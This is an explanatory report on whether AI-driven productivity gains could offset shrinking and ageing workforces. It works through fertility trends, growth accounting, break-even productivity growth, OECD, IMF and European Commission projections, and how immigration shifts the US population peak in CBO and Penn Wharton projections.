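# Whether AI-driven productivity gains can offset a shrinking working-age population for economic growth

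## What is shrinking, and which kind of growth is at stake

Birth rates have fallen in almost every country since the middle of the twentieth century, and in most rich countries and China they are now below the level that keeps a population constant. Fewer births mean fewer young people starting work about two decades later, so many economies can expect fewer workers in each coming decade while the number of retired people keeps rising. Output depends on how many hours people work and how much they produce per hour, so a country with fewer workers can hold its output steady only if each hour yields more or the remaining workers work longer. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest candidate for raising output per hour. United Nations demographers Menozzi, Spoorenberg and Bassarsky (2024) have already recommended that countries with ageing populations past their peak use technology, "including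 automation, to improve productivity at all ages".

### Births, and the delay before they matter

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. The replacement rate is the fertility rate that keeps a population roughly constant from one generation to the next without migration. It is about 2.1 rather than 2 because women have slightly more boys than girls, and some girls die before they can have children.

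The world's total fertility rate was about 5 in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put it at 2.3, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate that global fertility is likely below replacement as of 2026, which no war or pandemic had ever caused. The two economists were surprised to find that the fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), a blog post that includes the paper's abstract.

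The total fertility rate can be a misleading guide to the future because it covers a single year and falls when women merely postpone having children. If the average age at which women give birth rises by a tenth of a year every year, the rate comes out about a tenth too low, even though no woman ends up with fewer children. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, therefore separates these yearly rates from cohort rates, which count the children that women of one generation have over their lives. Cohort rates determine how large the next generation is.

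The fertility rate almost directly determines the size of each generation, and small differences compound. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, quoted by the economics blogger Noah Smith, compares two low rates. At 1.56 children per woman, each generation is 76 per cent the size of the last, and the population falls by about 0.9 per cent a year, leaving roughly 40 per cent after a century. At 0.75, close to South Korea's recent rate, each generation is 37 per cent the size of the last, and about 3.5 per cent of the population remains after a century.

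A fall in births takes about twenty years to reach the workforce. In a hypothetical country where one million children are born every year, everyone lives to exactly 80, and working age is 20 to 64, the population is 80 million, of whom 45 million are of working age. If births drop to 700,000 a year and stay there, the number of working-age adults does not change for twenty years, but the population falls to 74 million because there are fewer children. If each working-age adult produces as much as before, output per person rises by 8 per cent, which economists call the demographic dividend. After year 20, the smaller generations begin to turn 20 while full-sized ones turn 65, and the working-age group shrinks by 300,000 people a year. By year 65 it is down to 31.5 million in a population of 60.5 million, and output per person is about 7 per cent below where it began.

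The OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio* reports that average fertility in the organisation's mostly rich member countries fell below replacement in the mid-1980s, but the large losses of working-age people are still to come. It projects that the population aged 20 to 64 will shrink by 13 per cent across these countries by 2064, or 0.33 per cent a year. The projected fall is more than 30 per cent in Japan and more than 35 per cent in South Korea, while Canada's working-age population is projected to grow by about 10 per cent and Australia's by 20 per cent.

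### How large the decline is

A second common measure is the crude birth rate, the number of births per 100 people in a year. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026), a study of how birth rates relate to later growth, reports that the world's crude birth rate fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025. It is now 0.63 in China, 0.6 in Japan and 0.46 in South Korea. The crude rate depends on how many women of childbearing age a country has as well as on how many children each of them has, but together with the death rate it gives the population change before migration. A country with 0.6 births and 1.2 deaths per 100 people, for example, loses 0.6 per cent of its population a year before migration is counted.

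Acemoglu and colleagues also attribute to the United Nations a projection that China, Japan and South Korea will lose 20 to 30 per cent of their populations between 2023 and 2050. The UN's own summary implies smaller losses. It projects that China will lose 204 million people between 2024 and 2054, about 14 per cent, and Japan 21 million, about 17 per cent, as Sun (2024) reported in *China's population facing 'largest absolute population loss', UN says*. A fall of 20 to 30 per cent is closer to what the OECD projects for people of working age. The number of workers can fall much faster than the total population.

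### Fewer people, or older people

A population declines when the number of people falls, and it ages when the share who are old rises. The two usually happen together because low birth rates cause both, but either can happen alone, and they harm different kinds of growth.

Population decline and population ageing can happen separately. Suppose a country has 100 people: 20 under the age of 20, 60 aged 20 to 64, and 20 aged 65 or over. If one in ten of every age group emigrates, the population falls to 90, split 18, 54 and 18, but there are still 33 old people for every 100 of working age. If instead nobody leaves, but low births and longer lives change the mix to 15, 55 and 30, the population stays at 100 and the number of old people for every 100 of working age rises to 55.

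If each working-age adult goes on producing the same amount, output falls by 10 per cent in the country that declined and by about 8 per cent in the country that aged. Output per person is unchanged in the country that declined, because only 90 people now share the output, but it falls by about 8 per cent in the country that aged, where 100 people still do. Acemoglu and colleagues use war to separate the two effects, comparing civilian deaths in the Second World War, which mainly reduced populations, with military deaths, which also raised the average age of the workforce.

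The rise from 33 to 55 is close to what the OECD projects for its average member over thirty years. The increase is much larger in East Asia.

| People aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 20 to 64 | 2024 | 2054 | 2084 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 32.6 | 55.2 | 67.7 |
| United States | 30.8 | 42.9 | 52.7 |
| Japan | 54.9 | 80.0 | 81.6 |
| China | 23.1 | 64.2 | 115.9 |
| South Korea | 29.3 | 84.5 | 122.0 |

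Much of Japan's ageing has already happened, while most of South Korea's and China's is still to come. The figures are projections from the UN's medium scenario, and the later columns depend on future birth rates. The 2054 figures are more certain, since almost everyone who will be over 30 then is already alive.

### People of working age, people who work, and hours

"The workforce" can refer to three quantities. The working-age population is everyone in a fixed age band, whether or not they work. The OECD uses 20 to 64, other studies use 15 to 64, and Acemoglu and colleagues use 20 to 70. The labour force is everyone of any age who works or is looking for work. It excludes a 40-year-old who stays at home with children but includes a 72-year-old shopkeeper. Total hours worked is the number of people in work multiplied by their average hours.

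Apart from migration, births and deaths determine the size of the working-age population decades ahead. The labour force and total hours worked can grow for a long time while that population shrinks, because people retire later, more women take jobs, or part-timers work longer hours. They can also fall faster than the population if workers choose more free time as their incomes rise.

### One decade on five measures

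Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Economists divide it by different things to answer different questions, and the answers can conflict. The table shows an invented country over ten years. Its population is ageing, but many people delay retirement, so the number in work stays the same. Prices are constant, and nobody is unemployed, so the labour force equals the number in work.

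| | Start | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 96 million | −4% |
| People aged 20 to 64 | 60 million | 54 million | −10% |
| People in work, any age | 45 million | 45 million | 0 |
| Hours per worker per year | 1,800 | 1,750 | −2.8% |
| **Total GDP** | $3,000 billion | $2,940 billion | −2% |
| **GDP per head** | $30,000 | $30,625 | +2.1% |
| **GDP per working-age adult** | $50,000 | $54,444 | +8.9% |
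| **GDP per worker** | $66,667 | $65,333 | −2% |
| **GDP per hour worked** | $37.04 | $37.33 | +0.8% |

A finance minister could truthfully call this decade a recession, and a statistician could truthfully call it a boom. The measures fit together by multiplication:

GDP per head = GDP per hour × hours per worker × (workers ÷ working-age adults) × (working-age adults ÷ population)

Over the ten years, output per hour rises from $37.04 to $37.33, annual hours per worker fall from 1,800 to 1,750, workers per working-age adult rise from 0.75 to 0.83, and the working-age share of the population falls from 0.6 to 0.56. Only output per hour reflects better technology or better-organised work, and it barely changes. Most of the apparent boom in GDP per working-age adult comes from the rise in workers per working-age adult, because the number of people over 64 in work rises from three million to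 six million, and the measure counts their output but excludes them from the working-age population it divides by.

People who worry about falling births often have different measures in mind. Total GDP matters for public debt, because a government owes a fixed sum whatever happens to its population. If the invented country's government owed $3,000 billion at the start and borrowed nothing more, its debt would still rise from 100 to 102 per cent of GDP. Total GDP also affects national power, because armies and research programmes draw on the whole of a country's output. This is why Smith treats a shrinking population as a danger separate from ageing. Living standards depend on GDP per head, since children and pensioners consume as well as workers. Pensions funded by current workers' contributions depend on the number of workers per retired person and on what those workers earn.

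Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao argue in *The Wealth of Working Nations* (2024) that as rich countries age, GDP per head becomes a misleading measure of how well an economy uses the labour it has. They divide GDP by the population aged 15 to 64 instead, which changes the ranking of countries. Despite its reputation for stagnation, Japan grew by 31.9 per cent per working-age adult between 1998 and 2019, compared with 29.5 per cent in the United States, according to the paper's abstract. Japan was also the fastest-growing G7 country on this measure between 2008 and 2019, at 1.5 per cent a year, according to the Cato Institute's *Different GDP Measures Help Answer Different Questions*.

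Smith objects that working-age adults do not create GDP "just by eating and breathing"; they have to work. He thinks output per hour is the better measure, and that output per employed person is usually a good substitute where data on hours are missing. He criticizes Acemoglu and colleagues more harshly for using "GDP per worker" as shorthand for GDP per adult aged 20 to 70. He adds that people ultimately care about GDP per head.

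The invented country supports much of Smith's complaint, since GDP per working-age adult rose by 8.9 per cent while GDP per worker fell. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors grant that some people over 64 work and that one can divide by workers or hours instead. But GDP per working-age adult has a use that Smith does not discuss. People choose their hours and retirement age partly in response to the economy, whereas past births largely determine how many adults of each age a country has. A researcher who wants to know how low birth rates affected an economy, through every channel including later retirement, therefore has reason to divide by working-age adults. Someone who wants to know what a technology added has to divide by hours, because otherwise a rise in employment would look like a rise in productivity.

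### The claim as a chain of premises

"AI can offset a shrinking workforce" is a claim about sizes, and it holds only if each link in a chain holds.

1. Labour falls by some amount. After immigration and later retirement have done what they can, total hours worked drop by a certain percentage a year.
2. AI adds some amount. It raises output per hour by a certain percentage a year above what other improvements would have brought, and it does so in the kinds of work that lack workers.
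3. What AI adds exceeds what the loss of labour takes away. How much is enough depends on the measure. To keep total GDP level, higher output per hour has to cover the whole fall in hours. To keep GDP per head level, it has to cover only the part by which hours fall faster than the population. In the invented country hours fell more slowly than the population, so GDP per head would have risen even with no gain in output per hour.
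4. The decline does not itself reduce what technology adds. Scarce workers may push firms to automate sooner, which would help the claim. Fewer customers and fewer researchers may slow the arrival of new technology, which would hurt it.

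## The arithmetic of growth with fewer workers

Economists estimate what a loss of workers costs by splitting the growth of output into parts, a method they call growth accounting. A country produces its output with labour and with capital, meaning the machines, buildings and software that last for years. Output can grow because either of these grows, or because the country gets more out of the same amounts of both:

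output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

Labour is measured by the number of workers or, better, by the hours they work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive, about 0.6 in many countries. The capital share is the rest, about 0.4, which goes to the owners of capital.

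The shares appear in the formula because of an assumption that firms compete for workers and so pay each one roughly what one more worker would add to output. If workers together earn 60 per cent of national income, 1 per cent more labour therefore adds about 0.6 per cent to output. In practice, some firms face little competition and pay workers less than they add. Where that is common, losing workers reduces output by more than the labour share implies.

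### Why TFP is a residual

Statisticians don't measure TFP directly, but calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. Suppose output grows by 2 per cent in a year when capital grows by 3 per cent and hours worked by 0.5 per cent. Capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth (0.4 × 3) and labour for 0.3 points (0.6 × 0.5), so TFP growth is the other 0.5 points. Economists also call TFP growth the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, who published the method in 1957.

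New technology raises TFP, but so does anything else that increases output and is missing from the capital and labour figures, such as better management, or better-educated workers if statisticians count only hours. Errors in the data also affect TFP. It often falls in recessions because machines stand idle, even though the technology is no worse.

AI can appear in more than one term of the formula. When a firm buys servers to run AI, statisticians count the purchase as investment, and the ordinary return on it appears as capital growth. When the firm's existing staff and computers produce more, the gain appears as TFP growth.

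### One per cent fewer workers a year

Take a country with a constant workforce and TFP growth of 0.6 per cent a year. Its capital grows by 1 per cent a year and so does its output, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Then its workforce starts to shrink by 1 per cent a year.

That rate is realistic for the fastest-ageing countries. Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025), in the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2025*, project that the population aged 20 to 64 will fall by more than 30 per cent between 2023 and 2060 in a quarter of OECD countries, or about 1 per cent a year. They project a fall of 46 per cent in South Korea, or about 1.7 per cent a year, and 8 per cent across the OECD, or about 0.2 per cent a year. The OECD average gives more weight to large countries such as the United States, where the IMF expects no decline in the working-age population.

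What happens to output depends on what happens to capital.

| Growth per year (%) | Workforce constant | Workforce shrinks, capital growth unchanged | Workforce shrinks, capital growth slows as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Capital | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Labour | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Output** | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| **Output per worker** | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If capital goes on growing as before, output growth falls by 0.6 points, the labour share times the 1 per cent loss of labour. The loss is less than a full point because machines and buildings do not retire along with the workers, so each remaining worker has more of them. Economists call this capital deepening. Subtracting labour growth from both sides of the formula shows its effect:

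growth in output per worker = TFP growth + (capital share × growth in capital per worker)

In the middle column, capital per worker grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the growth of output per worker.

Capital deepening fades, however. A warehouse with too few staff earns less, and firms that expect fewer workers build fewer warehouses. If a country invests a steady share of its output, its capital eventually grows only as fast as its output. The last column shows this outcome, with output growth a full point lower. The adjustment is slow. If 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, the country needs about 23 years to get halfway there, by which time the loss has risen from 0.6 to 0.8 points. A government could therefore see a mild slowdown in the first decade and underestimate the eventual loss.

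The IMF's projections include the same mechanism. In *The Rise of the Silver Economy*, a chapter of the April 2025 *World Economic Outlook*, Gruss, Huang and colleagues (2025) expect shrinking workforces to reduce the need for investment and ageing populations to save more, both of which push interest rates down. They add that investment might hold up if scarce labour leads firms to buy labour-saving technology, but their model leaves this out.

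### Break-even productivity growth

Break-even productivity growth is the growth in output per worker needed to keep output level, or on a stated path, as the workforce shrinks. Output is the number of workers multiplied by output per worker, so output growth is roughly the sum of the two growth rates. If the workforce falls by 1 per cent a year, output per worker has to grow by about 1 per cent a year (exactly 1.01) to keep GDP level, and by about 3 per cent (exactly 3.03) to keep GDP growing at 2 per cent. After 30 years of this decline, the country has 26 per cent fewer workers, and each has to produce 35 per cent more to keep GDP where it was.

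To find the TFP growth that this takes, suppose that capital grows as fast as output, as it does in the long run. Putting output growth in place of capital growth and rearranging gives

TFP growth = labour share × growth in output per worker

Growth of 1 per cent in output per worker therefore requires TFP growth of 0.6 per cent, and growth of 3 per cent requires 1.8 per cent. Capital deepening supplies the rest. If capital did not grow, keeping GDP growing at 2 per cent would require TFP growth of 2.6 per cent.

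The formula also helps in comparing forecasts about AI. A forecast that AI will add 0.6 points a year to TFP is equivalent, in the long run, to one that it will add 1 point a year to output per worker. Comparing a TFP forecast with a labour productivity target without converting it therefore understates the forecast effect of AI.

Recent productivity growth is near the lower of the two break-even rates and far from the higher one. Labour productivity across the OECD grew by 1.2 per cent in 2024, twice the 2023 rate, according to OECD figures. The 2024 rate would be enough to keep GDP from falling in a country losing 1 per cent of its workers a year, but the 2023 rate would not. The OECD's statisticians suggest that AI may have contributed, citing gains in 29 member countries despite skill shortages and an uncertain economy. This evidence is weak because productivity growth often changes this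 much from year to year.

Keeping GDP level is also a modest aim. "Offsetting" the loss of workers may instead mean that the economy keeps growing as fast as it did before. In the example that was 1 per cent a year, so output per worker would have to grow by 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and TFP by 1.2 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. Whatever the country's earlier growth rate, AI has to add one percentage point a year to the growth of output per worker, on top of the productivity growth the country would have had anyway.

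### Output per head

In growth rates, the earlier formula for GDP per head reduces to

growth in GDP per head = growth in output per worker + growth in the share of people who work

If the example country's population falls by 0.4 per cent a year and its workforce by 1 per cent, the share of people who work falls by about 0.6 per cent a year. Output per worker then has to grow by about 0.6 per cent a year to keep GDP per head level.

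| Aim, with labour falling 1% and population 0.4% a year | Growth needed in output per worker (%) | TFP growth needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep GDP per head level | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Keep GDP level | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Raise GDP per head by 1% a year | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Raise GDP by 1% a year, as before the decline | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Raise GDP by 2% a year | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The equation for GDP per head is true by definition, but its two parts, output per worker and the share of people in work, could still be linked. If a fall in the share in work caused output per worker to rise, that rise would offset part of the loss. Kotschy and Bloom (2023), in *Population Aging and Economic Growth*, tested this with data on 145 countries from 1950 to 2015. They used the working-age share of the population instead of the share in work, because employment rises and falls with the business cycle, and they controlled for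 growth in capital and education. If output per worker did not respond, a 1 per cent rise in the working-age share should have raised income per head by 1 per cent.

At first they found an effect of only 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. But economic growth also changes the age structure, for example by attracting migrants, which could distort the result. They therefore used only the part of each change that they could predict from the number of people aged 15 to 19 at the start of each five-year period, since those teenagers would soon reach working age regardless of economic growth. They then estimated an effect of 0.8 to 1.0 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from 1 per cent.

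On this evidence, TFP did not rise by itself to make up for having fewer workers. But the data end in 2015, when the long decline of the working-age share in rich countries had barely begun. The estimates are also so imprecise that a modest response of 0.1 or 0.2 would be hard to detect.

### What official projections assume

Projections from international bodies give values for these terms in real countries. They differ in what they measure and, more importantly here, in how they treat productivity.

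Gruss and colleagues at the IMF simulated 69 economies, which account for about two-thirds of world output, in a model where people of each generation work, save and retire. They project that world output will grow 1.1 percentage points a year more slowly in 2025–50 than in 2016–18, and they attribute about 0.8 points of that slowdown to demography. Growth in output per head slows by 0.6 points. China's growth falls by 2.7 points, partly because its rapid catch-up with richer countries is ending. India's growth falls by 0.7 points, and Japan's economy shrinks.

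In the model, each country's TFP growth depends on how fast TFP grows in the most advanced economies, how quickly the country catches up with them, and how its demography affects innovation and the founding of new firms. The lost growth that the IMF attributes to demography can therefore include the effect of slower technical progress as well as fewer workers. The model leaves out AI and automation as responses to ageing. It also relies on the United Nations' medium projections, which assume that birth rates will eventually recover in many countries, although demographers have repeatedly revised their fertility projections downward.

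In a simpler OECD calculation, Bassanini and colleagues assume that output per worker keeps growing at a constant rate and that people in each group enter and leave work at current rates. As the population ages, annual growth in GDP per head across the OECD falls from 1.0 per cent in the 2010s to 0.6 per cent in 2024–60, which leaves GDP per head 14 per cent lower in 2060 than it would otherwise have been.

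With productivity growth held constant, the whole slowdown has to come from the share of people in work, yet that share falls by only 1.9 percentage points by 2060. A little under half of the OECD's people work, so this is a decline of about 0.1 per cent a year. The other 0.3 points of the slowdown seem to come from the end of a boost that rich countries had in the 2010s, when the share in work was rising. The same arithmetic implies that output per worker grows by about 0.7 per cent a year in the projection, which corresponds to TFP growth of about 0.4 per cent.

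Bassanini and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI alone could make up for the decline in labour, and their projection does not test this because it includes no extra productivity from AI. An OECD editorial published with the chapter goes further, saying AI is not a "silver bullet for a lack of human workers". To restore the growth of the 2010s, output per worker would have to grow 0.4 percentage points a year faster than the projection assumes. That is a large addition to a rate of 0.7 per cent, but much less than the full point the example country needs.

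The European Union's population will peak at 453 million in 2029 and fall to 445 million by 2050, according to the European Commission's *Long-term labour market implications of demographic changes in the EU* (2026), a summary of projections for its next Ageing Report. The Commission expects more women and older people to work, but not enough to offset the decline in the working-age population.

The European Commission's *2024 Ageing Report* (2023), the previous round of projections, projected that the EU's potential output, meaning what its economy can produce without overheating, would grow by almost 1.5 per cent a year over the long term. The Commission warned that growth would be lower if TFP grew more slowly than assumed. By the arithmetic above, a shortfall of 0.2 points in TFP growth would at first reduce output growth by 0.2 points, and in the long run, as investment adjusted, by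 about 0.3. The Commission assumes a rate of TFP growth instead of deriving it from particular technologies, so AI affects the projection only if the assumed rate allows for it.

### Working longer, in better health

None of these losses is fixed. The euro area's labour force aged 15 to 74 reached a record 173 million in 2025 despite the ageing population, according to Consolo, Dias Da Silva and colleagues (2026), writing for the European Central Bank. They attribute much of the increase to older, better-educated and foreign workers. This change in the mix of workers has also contributed to a fall in average hours, so total hours have grown less than the number of workers.

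Extra workers can also hide weak productivity. The Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies reports in *EU growth remains weak and is increasingly labour-driven* that growth in the EU comes increasingly from more people working and less from higher output per hour. A country can grow this way only while it has people to bring into work. Suppose the example country has 40 million workers and 5 million people aged 65 to 69, a quarter of whom work. Raising that share to half would add 1.25 million workers, enough to offset about three years of decline at 1 per cent a year. After that, the workforce would shrink as fast as before, although from a higher level.

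The IMF's baseline already includes much of this. Gruss and colleagues assume that the actual retirement age rises by one month a year for 60 years in most countries, five years in all. They also assume that older people's health will keep improving, though more slowly than before, and estimate that this adds 0.4 points a year to world growth in 2025–50. Without it, growth would slow by 1.5 points instead of 1.1. The contribution falls to about 0.1 points in 2050–75.

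The estimate is based on surveys of people aged 50 and over in 41 countries. People aged 70 in 2022 did as well as people aged 53 in 2000 in tests of memory, orientation, verbal fluency and basic mathematics. Gruss and colleagues estimate that a decade of such improvement makes an older person about 20 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force, lengthens the average working week by six hours and raises earnings by 30 per cent.

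These effects are very large, and the method may exaggerate them. To separate cause from correlation, the IMF's economists treated the onset of chronic diseases, such as diabetes and heart conditions, as chance variation in health. But a heart condition can stop someone from working without affecting their memory, so some of the estimated benefit of sharper minds probably comes from better general health, which has improved more slowly than cognition. The effect on participation is also smaller for people in their 60s and 70s than for people in their 50s.

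Kotschy and Bloom project the effect of ageing on growth under two definitions of old age. One is the usual threshold of 65. The other is the age at which people can expect to live another 15 years, which rises with longevity. In the United States that age was about 65 in 1970 and 72 just before the Covid-19 pandemic, and demographers predict that it will reach 76 by 2050. Kotschy and Bloom project that, without ageing, income per head in OECD countries would grow by 2.5 per cent a year between 2020 and 2050. Ageing would lower that rate by 0.8 percentage points if working age ends at 65, but by only 0.4 points if it ends at the moving threshold.

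Kotschy and Bloom treat the two figures as bounds, with the true loss of growth depending on pensions, employers and people's own wishes. The 0.4 is the optimistic bound because it assumes that Americans aged 75 in 2050 will behave much as their grandparents did at 64, and many people use a longer life for a longer retirement. They did find that the threshold rises with grip strength and with the number of words that older people can recall from a list. But those relationships are loose, and Kotschy and Bloom could check them in only 22 countries.

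Governments can also try to raise employment above its current trend. Gruss and colleagues simulated three policies together: improving older workers' health, raising retirement ages where people live long after they stop working, and closing three-quarters of the gap between men's and women's labor force participation by 2040. Together these add about 0.6 percentage points a year to world growth in 2025–50, close to three-quarters of the loss from demography. Over the whole period to 2100 they add only 0.3 points a year, against a demographic loss of 1.1, because most of the gain comes early.

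Bassanini and colleagues estimate that closing the employment gap between men and women in the OECD would add 0.2 points a year to growth in GDP per head. The gain from older workers would be larger, at 0.26 points, if the rate at which they leave work fell to that of the best-performing tenth of countries and the gender gap among them closed. If countries achieved two-thirds of the possible gains, including those from migration, growth in GDP per head would be 0.9 per cent a year instead of 0.6.

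How much AI has to add therefore depends heavily on these reforms. To restore the OECD's earlier growth in GDP per head over the decades to 2060, output per worker would have to grow about 0.4 percentage points a year faster if governments did nothing, and about 0.1 points faster if they achieved two-thirds of the reforms' potential. Gruss and Noureldin (2025), in *Sustaining Growth in an Aging World*, consider the IMF's scenario within reach, since most of the countries they studied made comparable progress over the past two decades. But Bassanini and colleagues call the OECD's targets very ambitious and warn that reaching them would take costly policies. After mid-century, the reforms matter less even in the IMF's simulations, and productivity has to make up for more of the loss.

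## How immigration moves the date at which a population peaks

Immigration adds people to a country, usually young adults, and a steady inflow can delay population decline by decades.

### How demographers build a projection

Demographers start with the number of men and women of each age. For each coming year they apply a death rate to every age group, multiply the number of women of each age by a birth rate to get the newborns, and add net immigration, the number of people who move in minus the number who leave. Then everyone is a year older, and they repeat the calculation. The totals follow a simple identity:

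population next year = population this year + births − deaths + net immigration

Natural increase is births minus deaths. In an ageing country it shrinks year by year, and the crossover year is the first in which deaths exceed births. The population would peak around then without migration, but net immigration delays the peak until the excess of deaths over births has grown as large as net immigration.

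Suppose natural increase (births minus deaths) is 200,000 people this year and falls by 50,000 every year. Without net immigration, the population peaks in year 4. If 400,000 more people arrive than leave each year, it peaks in year 12, when deaths exceed births by 400,000. With net immigration of 800,000 a year, it peaks in year 20. Migrants' children would delay the peak further.

A "without immigration" scenario sets net immigration to zero and keeps birth and death rates at each age unchanged, so it leaves out possible responses such as people retiring later because wages have risen. The result also depends on when the scenario starts. A country that closes its borders today loses the future children of the migrants who would have come, so its deaths begin to exceed its births earlier than in the projection that includes migration.

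### The United States: 2030 or 2056

*The Demographic Outlook* (January 2026), by the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office, projects that the US population will grow from 349 million in 2026 to 364 million in 2056, then shrink. In this projection, deaths exceed births from 2030, so immigration delays the peak by about 26 years.

CBO expects net immigration of 570,000 in 2026, rising to an average of 1.2 million a year from 2037, close to the 1990–2021 average of 1.1 million. Net immigration from 2026 to 2056 totals roughly 35 million people. Since the population grows by only 15 million, deaths must exceed births by about 20 million. Without these migrants, the United States would have at most about 330 million people in 2056, and probably fewer, because many of the projected births are to migrants. CBO puts the total fertility rate in 2026 at 1.79 for foreign-born women and 1.53 for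 women born in the country.

CBO says the population would begin to shrink in 2030 without immigration. That date assumes that migrants keep arriving and having children until then. CBO projects that the number of people aged 25 to 54, who are the most likely to work, will grow until 2042 and then fall.

### Why the crossover year moved

In November 2023, CBO (2023) expected immigration to account for all population growth starting in 2042. CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2024) moved that date to 2040, and three more revisions followed within two years. The January 2025 figures come from a summary reprinted in Criminal Law Library Blog's *U.S. Demographic Outlook 2025-2055*, and the year projected in September 2025 comes from Groves (2025), *Trump says he wants a 'baby boom'*.

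| CBO outlook | Deaths exceed births from | Long-run fertility rate | Net immigration, 2025 and 2026 together | Population at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2040 | 1.70 | 4.4 million | 383 million (2054) |
| January 2025 | 2033 | 1.60 | 3.6 million | 372 million (2055) |
| September 2025 | 2031 | 1.57 | about 1 million | 367 million (2055) |
| January 2026 | 2030 | 1.53 | 1 million | 364 million (2056) |

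CBO does not separate the effects of immigration and fertility on the crossover year, but its figures allow a rough estimate. A fall in the fertility rate from 1.70 to 1.60 reduces births by about 6 per cent, or some 200,000 a year. A million fewer immigrants reduce births by much less, about 25,000 a year if 400,000 of them would have been women of childbearing age who had 1.8 children each over about thirty years. Deaths hardly change, because most migrants are young.

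By this estimate, lower fertility explains most of the seven-year move from 2040 to 2033. CBO had also cut its immigration forecast, partly because of a June 2024 order suspending most entries at the southern border, but the cut for 2025 and 2026 was only 800,000 people. The move from 2033 to 2031 is due more to immigration policy. CBO removed about 2.6 million net immigrants from 2025 and 2026, which lowers births by about 65,000 a year, while its small cut in fertility lowers them by about 45,000. Deportations were a minor part of the immigration cut, since Groves reports that CBO expected the administration's measures to remove about 320,000 people over ten years. The last move, to 2030, is due almost entirely to fertility, since CBO barely changed its immigration forecast for the years before 2029.

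CBO now expects 8 million fewer people in 2055 than it did in January 2025. It attributes the reduction up to 2035 mainly to lower immigration, and most of the later reduction to lower fertility. From 2036 to 2055 it projects 200,000 fewer births a year, which adds up to 4 million people, half of the total reduction. Net immigration in those years is slightly higher than in the earlier forecast, by 70,000 people in 2035 and 130,000 in 2055, which offsets part of the early loss.

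The crossover year is thus a poor measure of the effect of immigration policy. It depends on births and deaths, which migrants affect slowly, whereas each migrant adds to the population immediately and so affects when it peaks.

### A second projection, and a possible fall in 2026

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, makes its own projections from individual and household data. In its May 2026 report, *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056*, the population grows from 343.5 million to 371.5 million and is still growing by 0.08 per cent a year in 2056. Its starting figure differs from CBO's because CBO also counts some Americans living abroad, such as those eligible for Social Security, the public pension system.

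Penn Wharton projects that deaths will not outnumber births until the mid-2030s. By 2056 the excess of deaths will subtract 0.29 per cent a year from the population and migration will add 0.37 per cent. In CBO's projection both figures are about 0.34 per cent, so they cancel out. Small differences in assumptions, such as a long-run fertility rate of 1.58 instead of 1.53, are enough to move the peak past 2056. The Social Security trustees assume a much higher fertility rate, which climbs back to 1.90 by 2045, and they project a larger population than CBO does.

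Penn Wharton expects employment to grow from 164.1 million to 176.6 million, or about 0.25 per cent a year, while net migration adds an average of 0.36 per cent a year to the population. If migrants were as likely to work as everyone else, employment would shrink by about 0.1 per cent a year without migration. The actual decline would be larger, because migrants are more often of working age.

Both projections may already be out of date for 2026. Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute and Wendy Edelberg and Tara Watson of the Brookings Institution estimate that about 615,000 more people will leave the United States than enter it this year, with a range of 340,000 to 890,000. According to 财联社's *美国总人口，今年或迎史上首次下降* (2026), a Chinese news report, their analysis implies that the population will fall for the first time since the first census in 1790. In 2023, the Census Bureau did not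 expect a decline until 2081. The decline could continue until 2028, according to *In a historic first, US population could shrink this year* (Henderson, 2026).

Whether the population grows or shrinks in 2026 is a closer call than the headlines suggest. Penn Wharton's figures imply about 690,000 more births than deaths this year. With that surplus, the population would still grow slightly if net outflow were 615,000, and would shrink only if outflow were in the upper part of the range. Veuger and his colleagues evidently expect a smaller surplus. The Census Bureau will publish its estimates for the year to July on 17 December.

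A one-year fall in population does not necessarily mean that the population has peaked. If net immigration returned to 1.2 million a year, the population would start growing again. If more people kept leaving than arriving, it would keep shrinking, because the surplus of births over deaths is also disappearing.

Veuger and his colleagues estimate that lower immigration reduced US GDP growth by 0.15 percentage points in 2025 and will reduce it by 0.16 to 0.21 points in 2026. White House officials see a smaller foreign-born population as a goal in itself and argue that it will ease pressure on housing and raise the wages of US-born workers. Having fewer immigrant workers could also lead employers to use more machines, as happened after the Bracero programme for Mexican farm workers ended in 1964.

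### Where migration delays the peak elsewhere

The United Nations' 2024 projections group 237 countries and areas by when their populations peak. The population has already peaked in 63 of them, which have 28 per cent of the world's people. The United Nations expects this group, which includes Japan and Russia, to lose 14 per cent of its people over thirty years. Another 48, including Brazil, Iran, Turkey and Vietnam, will peak between 2025 and 2054. The other 126 will probably grow through 2054. The United States is in this last group only because the projection assumes that immigration continues.

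The UN expects immigration to soften population decline in 50 countries and areas, and emigration to worsen it in 14 places where fertility is already extremely low. Young adults who leave have any later children elsewhere, so emigration brings forward both the year when deaths first exceed births and the year when the population peaks.

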